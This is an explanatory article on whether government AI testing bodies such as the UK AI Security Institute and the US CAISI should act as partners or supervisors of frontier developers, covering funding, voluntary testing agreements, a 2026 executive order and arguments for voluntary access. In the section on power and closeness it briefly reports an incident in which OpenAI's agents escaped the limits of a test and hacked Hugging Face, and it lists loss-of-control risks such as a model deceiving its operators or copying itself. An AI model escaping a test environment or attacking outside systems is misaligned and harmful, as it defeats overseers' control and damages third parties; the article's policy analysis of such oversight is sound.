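# Should government AI institutes be partners or supervisors of frontier AI developers?

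## What are government AI institutes, and how does a partner differ from a supervisor?

A government AI institute is a public body that tests the most advanced AI models and studies their risks. Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry, so even its developer has to test it to find out the full range of what people can do with it. Institutes do some of this testing, ideally before the developer releases the model to the public (pre-deployment testing).

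The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. According to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had followed by late 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) points out that the earliest institutes have no regulatory powers. They rely on voluntary access, which a developer grants and may withdraw, so their proper role is disputed. A partner works with developers by agreement and has no power over them, while a supervisor can demand information from a company and act on what it finds, as a financial supervisor does with a bank.

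### Why governments wanted their own testers

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. The developers were talking to the government before the institute existed, which may partly explain why it began as a partner.

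The government made its case for the institute in a founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers argued that most tests of advanced models took place inside the leading companies, that nobody outside them, including governments, could check the results, and that the companies followed no common quality standard. Some tests also require knowledge that states keep secret. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a chemical weapon, for example, a tester has to know what good advice would look like. The department concluded that only governments could run tests on matters of national security.

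Ministers also admitted that they did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it well. Rachovitsa describes the institutes as a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy, which fits the British paper well. These are all reasons to have a public tester, but they leave open whether it should need the company's consent.

### The British and American institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced an AI taskforce with an initial £100 million. Sunak presented its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and "UK AISI" is used for both names. The institute reports a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government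 promised it an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP did not say what period that sum covers, so the new yearly budget is unclear.

The American institute is much smaller. President Biden's administration founded it in the same month as the British one and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff in October 2024 and reported $10 million in funding. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept it in the same agency, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

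Funding has hardly changed since. The Associated Press (2026) reported on 30 November that the American body, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. The name probably follows from a presidential order that bars federal agencies from using the words "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Britain funds the larger testing body, although OpenAI, Anthropic and the owner of Google DeepMind are all American companies.

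UK AISI also changed departments in July 2026, when the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which the institute had belonged. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, the department's functions go to several others, and UK AISI goes to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specifies that responsibility for the institute goes to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains an AI Taskforce.

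On 30 November 2026, the institute's website still named the old department at the foot of the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. But the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) is a sign that the transfer has taken effect. Leung is also security adviser to the AI Taskforce, whose job is to carry out the government's AI strategy and get the public sector to adopt the technology. The testers now sit closer to the Prime Minister, and next to colleagues whose task is to spread the use of AI.

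### What the founding paper promised

In 2023 the department gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" when AI advanced faster than anyone had expected, for Britain and for the rest of the world. It was to test models, do basic research on safety and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The planned tests covered four areas:

- help that a model could give to criminals, hackers or people seeking weapons;
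- harm to society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of safeguards, meaning the measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help;
- loss of control, for instance a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself without permission.

The institute is "not a regulator", the department wrote, and does not determine government regulation. It takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any model as safe. Its evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, have no pass mark and set no conditions for release. Part of the reason was scientific, as the department warned that evaluations might not reveal everything a model can do and might fail to prove that safeguards work. A certificate based on such tests would give more assurance than the tests could support, even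 if Parliament gave the institute regulatory powers.

The department could cite only pledges of access to companies' systems. The leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute, so that its researchers could carry out "unhindered" tests and share the results "as appropriate". The department was also working on ways for companies to lend staff to the institute and to respond to its findings, taking action where governments identified risks, but it described no penalty for a company that did neither.

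In the same paper, the department wrote that government should provide evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". The institute met that standard financially, because taxpayers fund it, but it depended on the companies it was testing for access to unreleased models.

### Power and closeness are separate questions

Political debate tends to mix the complaint that an institute cannot make developers do anything with the complaint that it, or the government around it, is too close to them. Both appear in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, to the AI minister. She asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient, or was considering legal requirements, after an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits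 of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. She also said it was a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

These problems need different remedies. A law obliging OpenAI to report incidents would do nothing about Clifford's two jobs, and his resignation from either job would not oblige OpenAI to report anything. Likewise, an institute's power to compel a company depends on the law, while its closeness to the company depends on daily contact, the movement of staff between the two, and how much each needs the other's favour. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations of power and closeness.

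| | Can compel the company | Cannot compel the company |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the company | Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants | UK AISI |
| Distant from the company | The EU's AI Office, in part | Outside researchers who test released models |

UK AISI says it works closely with developers, with "privileged access" to how they develop their models and a role in supporting their safety decisions. Nuclear inspectors are physically closer, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts them to work full time at the plants. Unlike UK AISI, they can enter the site without the operator's consent, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down. Outside researchers at universities and nonprofits often test a model only once it is on sale, through the same interface as any customer. They have no obligations to the developer, which has no duty to respond to them.

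The AI Office, which the European Union set up in 2024 to enforce its AI Act, only loosely fits its place in the table. Araujo and colleagues judged its mandate much broader and stronger than those of the first institutes, because it regulates. They also doubted at the time that it would be at the forefront of testing, given its resources, staff and access to the top companies. This suggests some distance from developers, but the office also has a unit for AI safety and works on codes of practice for the industry, so it is not entirely separate from them.

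An institute's relationship with developers can vary from one company to another. The founding paper put open-source systems within the British institute's scope, and testers can download a model without permission if its developer has published it in full. CAISI's brief includes voluntary agreements with developers and assessments of systems from rival countries, presumably without their makers' help in many cases. Institutes can also have influence without legal power. Araujo and colleagues thought it likely that the institutes' place in government had helped them negotiate access, since companies that refuse may face stricter rules later.

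Closeness between an institute and developers raises the fear of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. The textbook cases involve agencies that grant licences or set prices, decisions that an industry has good reason to want to influence. An institute without legal powers makes no such decisions, but it does need access to the next model. Capture there would be less visible, such as a softened sentence in a report or an awkward test that nobody asks to run. Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that closeness to industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. They also thought that being part of government had probably lowered the risk of capture compared with an industry-run body. In an arm's-length relationship, by contrast, neither side depends on the other's favour. Legal powers can remove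 an institute's need for permission while leaving shared careers and daily familiarity as they were.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

"Partner" and "supervisor" are broad labels, and real arrangements mix the two. Asking four questions shows how, and the answers for UK AISI are rather different from one another.

1. Who decides on access? For an unreleased model in Britain, the developer does. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Access also comes in degrees. A developer can hand over a model months or days before release, and with its safeguards on or off. With the safeguards on, a tester may learn how often the model refuses a dangerous request and little about what it could do if someone got past the refusal.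 A law that guaranteed access without settling such details could leave much of the control with the company.

2. Who decides what is published? The founding paper left this to the phrase "as appropriate". The developer has an interest in the answer, and so does the government. The directors' letter of 30 November, on the growing risks of AI, came out because the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A body at the centre of government can get a warning heard quickly. It may find it harder to publish one that ministers would rather keep quiet.

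3. Who can act on a finding? The institute can tell the company and the government, and the decision to release stays with the company. In May 2026 an MP asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether reliance on voluntary commitments through the institute was enough. Part of his answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), was that existing regulations apply to AI at the point of use and that the government had taken new powers to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content. Those measures bite once people are using a system, which is late if the finding concerns a model still in the laboratory. In November 2026 the Prime Minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation.

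4. Who pays and staffs the body? Taxpayers pay for UK AISI, which spares it the position of an auditor who bills the company under audit. Its staff come in part from the industry. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It would be hard to test such models well without people who have worked on them, so some closeness comes with competence. Public money also brings a duty to answer to Parliament, and there the record has a blemish. A committee inquiring into AI and the future of the workforce asked in July 2026 to meet the institute and got no confirmation until September, as its chair complained in a letter that UK Parliament published. The date on offer then fell in a parliamentary recess.

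## What do the agreements with developers give the institutes?

Governments and frontier developers have set out much of their cooperation in memoranda of understanding, which state what the parties intend but normally create no legal duty. The terms can still settle in advance what testers would otherwise have to request for every new model, such as a start date for testing or the removal of safeguards.

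### The American memoranda of 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the earliest American agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced them on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. Testers with early access can report a weakness while the developer can still change the model without disturbing customers. After release, they can study the version the public uses, which may have different safeguards.

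The parties also agreed to research together how to evaluate models and reduce the risks they find. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies, but the announcement contains no promise by the companies to adopt them. NIST also did not define a "major" new model, which leaves developers considerable discretion over which models qualify.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, pointed out that the memoranda did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

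NIST had presented the memoranda with developers as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They survived when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, probably because they depended only on the parties' consent. This also meant either side could reopen the terms, and the Trump administration did so.

### New and renegotiated agreements in May 2026

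On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships. The new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI strategy. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Neither NIST nor the spokesperson explained which clauses had changed.

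NIST's official page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses its newest name, is probably the best public guide to the directives. CAISI is to be the industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research. Its evaluations should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That last task makes it partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests, which brings it closer to them but doesn't change its power over them.

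NIST's release describes testing in more detail than the 2024 announcement did. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of government could take part and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

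The figure of 40 includes assessments done after release as well as before, and NIST did not give the split, the companies, the length of the tests or the results. The length matters because a body as small as CAISI could run 40 short tests much more easily than 40 long ones. "Frequently" means that developers sometimes kept the safeguards on, and NIST did not report whether testers had asked developers to remove them.

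The agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. Araujo and colleagues had suggested that companies cooperate partly to avoid stricter rules, and the timing is consistent with that. But the negotiations presumably began well before those reports, and the companies have other reasons to sign. For example, CAISI can use classified knowledge in its tests, which no private evaluator can do.

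Announced agreements now covered five developers. Meta was not among them, but it later signed the White House Accord, a separate voluntary pledge about companies' internal controls.

### Britain's testing and its broader memoranda

UK AISI routinely runs voluntary tests of advanced models before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, credited this access to "trusted relationships" and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example of a model tested before release.

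In 2025 the British government also signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover much more than testing. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first on 13 February, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Anthropic said it planned to explore how its model Claude could help people find government information and use public services online, and to cooperate further on innovation and economic development. Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services* reported that the company's existing research partnership with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks would continue.

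Kyle signed the next memorandum with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a partnership for growth, meant to speed up AI adoption and support the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services.

The Google DeepMind memorandum of 11 December puts more emphasis on security. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) states a "shared intent" to carry out the same action plan and to prepare Britain for transformative AI. It runs for 36 months and covers public services, scientific research and security, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025). In the notes to its press release, DSIT (2025) described the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding, with no financial commitments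 and no effect on future procurement decisions.

On the same day, Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum, this time with UK AISI itself. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), by William Isaac and Owen Larter of the company, describes it as a partnership on foundational security and safety research. The institute would get access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two would publish joint reports, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*. Of the British agreements, this one gives the institute the most concrete benefits. But research access is different from pre-deployment testing, because scientists may learn a great deal from a company's internal data and still not see a new model in time to warn anyone about it.

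The broader memoranda do more to bring the institutes closer to developers than to give the institutes power over them. In 2025 one department was responsible both for testing these companies' models and for getting them into public services. ITPro reported plans for a version of Google's Gemini built around the national curriculum, after a pilot in Northern Ireland in which teachers saved an average of ten hours a week. A damaging test result on Gemini would have been awkward for the ministers promoting it to schools. This is a reason for concern about the arrangement, but it isn't evidence that any test was affected. The DeepMind memorandum should run until December 2028, but one of its signatories no longer exists.

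Institutes have also signed agreements with one another. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to develop tests together, share information and exchange expert staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. A later technology memorandum between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, includes work on measurement and further staff exchanges. Britain made a similar agreement with Australia, which was still setting up its own institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026). These agreements can improve the tests, but they cannot improve an institute's access to unreleased models.

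### Executive Order 14409

Trump created another American route on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its section on new models deals with one danger, their ability to attack computer systems. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

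The process starts with secret benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for comparing models. Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop them in consultation with other officials. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults colleagues and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

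A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which may include operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The developer and the government choose these partners together. This early access is meant to let defenders use a powerful model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar one.

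Most of the conditions Trump attached protect the developer. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and to safeguards against insiders who might leak or steal the model. Developers' participation remains voluntary, and Trump ruled out any reading of the section that would authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but emphasised the institutions it creates, particularly the NSA's benchmarks and the review before release. The firm also called it the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, which overlooks the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier. The order's larger change is that security agencies will do most of the work of evaluating new models for the most dangerous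 hacking abilities. Its section on new models does not mention CAISI and gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, only a consulting role. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, according to its official page, so the American government has two voluntary ways to get access to unreleased models.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House confirmed this two days later but would not disclose the contents. The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the White House did not disclose when companies would begin using the framework. Because they had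 seen the draft, the three companies knew more about how they would be tested than Congress or the public could find out.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported that the White House had given no sign of when it might appear. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, had urged the administration to release it. A month later the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria. On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quoted Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who said officials were not publicly explaining their decisions on AI safety. The text probably remains secret, though none of this proves it.

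### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, made a more specific criticism on 9 October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a particular model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake at either stage. If the NSA wrongly puts a model below the threshold, the developer has no reason to offer the 30 days of access.

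The federation also objected that the order contains no public criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a model that finds software weaknesses could give one bank or security firm an advantage over another. Without public criteria, a company the government leaves out cannot tell whether it failed a test or lacked the right contacts.

The federation proposed two remedies. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation accepted that an additional assessor would take time and money, but argued that this was manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

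The research centres do not depend on money from AI developers, which addresses the worry about industry influence. But the federation's main complaint was that nobody checks the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, and the department already has contracts with these centres. The centres could catch technical errors. It is less certain that they would publicly contradict their own customer, and the classified material would limit what they could publish. The proposal for public criteria is easier to defend because outsiders could use the criteria without seeing any secret test.

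The Congressional Research Service had identified other weaknesses in July. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. A government store of sensitive information about models could also attract hackers. An independent assessor would help define covered models but could not make a reluctant company take part.

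### The four questions applied

| Arrangement | Who decides on access? | Who decides what is published? | Who can act on a finding? | Who pays and staffs the testers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda, 2024 | The developer | No public rule | The developer, after advice from the institutes | Taxpayers; a small team at NIST |
| US agreements, May 2026 | The developer, which also supplies versions with fewer safeguards | No public rule | The developer, through voluntary improvements | Taxpayers; CAISI and experts from other agencies |
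| UK government memoranda, 2025 | The developer | No public rule for test results | The developer | Taxpayers; UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind's memorandum with UK AISI, 2025 | The developer | The two plan joint publications | The developer | Taxpayers; UK AISI, working with company researchers |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | The developer, after the NSA has applied its threshold | Neither side has to publish | The developer; the government helps choose the early users | Taxpayers; mainly the NSA and other security agencies |

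A foreign government can interfere with an institute's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, but it reportedly dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British access thus depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies.

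An institute can also stop publishing results without a developer's veto or any change in its agreements. CAISI had published assessments of some models, but in August Congress began to ask why it had suddenly stopped, the Associated Press (AP) reported. CAISI had no permanent director, and two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Some people the AP quoted feared political interference, while others thought that closer contact with the White House could bring CAISI more attention and money.

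### Terms that remain open

The public can read more of the British agreements than of the American ones. DSIT published the text of its memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI linked to its memorandum in its announcement. NIST announced the American agreements in releases that summarise the terms but do not include the texts. Executive Order 14409 is public, but the framework that puts it into practice is not known to be public. Four terms matter most for judging how much protection the tests provide.

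Neither NIST release sets a minimum testing time. The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The 36 months in the DeepMind memorandum are how long the agreement lasts, not the time available to test a model. A published minimum would let outsiders tell a thorough evaluation from a hurried one.

The joint reports planned by Google DeepMind and UK AISI are useful for research, but both parties must agree to a joint report. An institute would need a different kind of promise from the developer to publish a critical finding alone. CBS News reported that under the American framework, neither the developer nor the administration has to disclose that a review took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra was reviewed because Altman chose to mention it, calling the process "productive".

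If testers found that a model could break into hospital networks, the agreements as announced would let them tell the developer and other officials. The 2024 memoranda provide for feedback, and NIST's May 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". Trump's order gives the NSA no power to delay a model's release. The government may have other ways to restrict a model. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, though not under the testing agreements.

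The American releases mention no end date or notice period for the agreements. A developer can leave a voluntary arrangement simply by not sending its next model. Journalists and members of parliament can at least ask why the testing stopped if both sides have announced a memorandum, but they may never learn that it stopped if the developer's participation is confidential.

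## Why would a government choose partnership?

Developers decide on access under every agreement described so far, and British ministers accepted this deliberately. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak (2023) said the state should not rely on developers "marking their own homework". He also declined to rush into regulation, saying that his government had a presumption in favour of innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The state would learn to test models first. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, gave MPs the same reason two weeks later, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

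Governments can steer a technology while it is new but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects, the technology is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, presented the new institutes as a way to gather evidence quickly.

On the day of the speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that Sunak was ignoring years of research into how AI works and into its social and ethical risks (Oxford Sparks, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). His objection is probably stronger for software already in use than for an unreleased model, whose abilities even its developer has to discover.

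Sunak's argument also doesn't explain why developers should be free to refuse access to their models. Parliament would need to know what makes a model safe before it could tell developers how to build one, so its lack of knowledge is a good reason to delay detailed safety rules. But it would need to know much less to make developers hand over a model for testing, since the point of the test is to find out how safe the model is.

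Ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. Sunak praised the country's tax and visa rules for investors and entrepreneurs, and expected that leading in safe AI would bring jobs. The government therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with developers, whatever the merits of voluntary testing.

### Developers know more than governments

A developer knows what data it used to train a model, which internal tests the model failed and which problems its engineers have only partly fixed. Outside testers can discover some of this by experiment, but may never discover the rest. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on how to regulate frontier AI, adds that the companies employ many of the leading safety researchers. The companies can pay these researchers far more than other research institutions can, and give them unrestricted access to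 models.

Developers also find it hard to share knowledge with one another. In its founding paper for the British institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that competition law and concerns about intellectual property can limit what firms exchange. The department hoped the institute could become a "trusted intermediary". If two companies separately found that their models helped with the same dangerous task, a body that both trusted could notice that the problem was shared. Companies would presumably rather confide in such a body than in an agency that might fine them.

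Schuett and colleagues accept that officials know less than developers and call a collaborative relationship between them "vital". But they want that relationship to sit inside a mandatory regime because, they argue, market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety. Regulators would have investigative powers, companies would have a duty to share information, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company chooses what to withhold, and officials who know less than the company cannot tell what is missing.

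Schuett and colleagues also respond to the worry that officials cannot supervise people who know more than they do. They argue that judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate is much easier than designing them. A regulator could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The developer would have to explain its own model, and officials would look for gaps in the explanation. Araujo and colleagues report that UK AISI has done research on safety cases, so a partner has already worked on a tool that a supervisor could use.

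This case is theoretical, and according to the chapter, other assumptions would favour stricter rules. Still, it shows that the knowledge gap is a reason for officials to work closely with engineers, whether or not those officials can demand documents.

### Help that is hard to order

A stronger argument for partnership is that it encourages candour. The British founding paper warned of an "evaluation-capability gap", in which testers underestimate what a system can do. A model might fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it the wrong tools. An engineer who knows the model may be able to tell them which. A resentful developer could obey a legal order by supplying the model and answering only the questions officials asked. The testers might then report that the model was less dangerous than it was.

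Parliament could put some of this help into law. A request for a version of a model without safeguards is specific enough to become a legal duty, and developers frequently but not always supply one under CAISI's voluntary agreements. Parliament could also set a minimum testing time and require the developer to make a qualified engineer available. Requiring candour would be much harder, because officials cannot ask about a failure they have never heard of, and a company that expects a fine has a reason not to mention it.

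But developers still have other reasons to keep quiet under voluntary arrangements. A company that tells UK AISI about a serious failure is telling the government, and ministers could respond with new laws or by buying from a rival. Parliament could also reduce the fear of punishment directly, for example by protecting companies from fines over failures they report promptly and fix.

Candour is therefore a good reason to separate the people who test models from the people who punish companies. It is a weaker reason to let developers refuse tests. A company would have little to fear from testers who could legally demand access but couldn't fine it, as long as a court or another agency dealt with refusals.

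### Models change faster than laws

Ministers also argued that legislation was too slow. In October 2023 Viscount Camrose, then AI minister, said the Online Safety Bill could not be the model for AI, because the technology might have "moved on" by the time a law passed. That bill originated under David Cameron, who left office in 2016, and had only just become law, according to PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. The following month Donelan claimed that the government could not wait a year for legislation, according to LBC's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* (2023).

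She made the same case to a Commons committee that December. In evidence published by UK Parliament, she said there would be no AI bill in that session and pointed to the agreement on pre-deployment testing that Britain had secured at Bletchley. Decision Marketing's *‘Never say never’ but Govt resists fresh calls for AI law* quotes her as saying that legislation "takes too long" and that the government did not want to "get it wrong". The European experience partly supports her. The EU began designing its AI Act in 2021, passed it in 2024 and then gave companies time to comply, while Britain had a working taskforce within months.

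But a slow legislature is a reason for an interim arrangement while it works on a law. Three years after Donelan said a year was too long to wait for a law, UK AISI still relies on voluntary access.

Specific rules, such as a speed limit, tend to go out of date faster than principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and adding detailed rules as good practice emerges. Principles cost more to enforce and leave companies less certain of their duties, but Schuett and colleagues think the few frontier developers are rich enough to cope.

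A duty to give testers access could be simpler still. The main difficulty is defining which models it covers. The EU uses training computation, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Schuett and colleagues regard such thresholds as a first filter because they consider computation only a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities only a proxy for risk. Parliament could let officials revise the threshold without a new act.

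Sunak's government did not present voluntary testing as permanent. In February 2024, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out ministers' thinking on binding requirements for the most powerful systems. Privacy Laws & Business noted in *No AI law for now but recognition that it may be needed* that this was the first time the government had recognised that such requirements might be needed. According to Computer Weekly, voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities.

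In conditions quoted by Computer Weekly, ministers said they would consider legislation only if they were not sufficiently confident that "all relevant parties" would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing law could not deal with the risks. Because the first condition covers all relevant parties, a refusal by even one important developer would weaken the case for relying on voluntary measures.

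### Hiring people who could work for a developer

Institutes compete for specialists with the companies they test but cannot match their salaries. Araujo and colleagues thought a focus on technical research had helped the first institutes recruit. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method. Both institutes were also small and fairly free of bureaucratic procedure. A regulator has to consult, give notice and defend its decisions in court, so someone who wants to study unreleased models may well prefer to work in a research laboratory than for a regulator.

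Recruitment can in turn help an institute get access. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA in 2026, argued that UK AISI built trust with companies partly by hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading developers. Her argument calls for some caution because she is a Google Public Policy Fellow, but the institute's director has also credited its access to trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told her that early political will, freedom to operate and funding contributed to its success, as well as talent.

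Bradley's list makes it hard to know how much the absence of regulatory powers contributed. The American institute also lacked these powers but was much smaller. Araujo and colleagues doubted that either Canada or the EU could lead in testing, although only the EU's body is a regulator. Money may explain as much as legal status does.

Even if enforcement work does put researchers off, a government could assign enforcement to lawyers and let the researchers do research. They might welcome a law that guaranteed them access to the models they had joined to study. The recruitment argument is mostly about what work the staff do, so it doesn't show whether access should be voluntary.

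### British law and American companies

For Britain, the best argument for voluntary access is that most frontier developers are foreign. Parliament can attach conditions to the sale of a model in Britain, but pre-deployment testing takes place before the model is on sale. It would be much harder for Parliament to make a Californian company hand over a model at that stage. The company could release the model in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all.

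Cooperation has given Britain more access to frontier models than its market size would suggest. Sunak boasted in 2023 that companies had trusted only the United Kingdom with privileged access to their models. In 2026, when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only non-American body to get access to assess its safety, according to CEPA. A British statute probably could not have secured that access.

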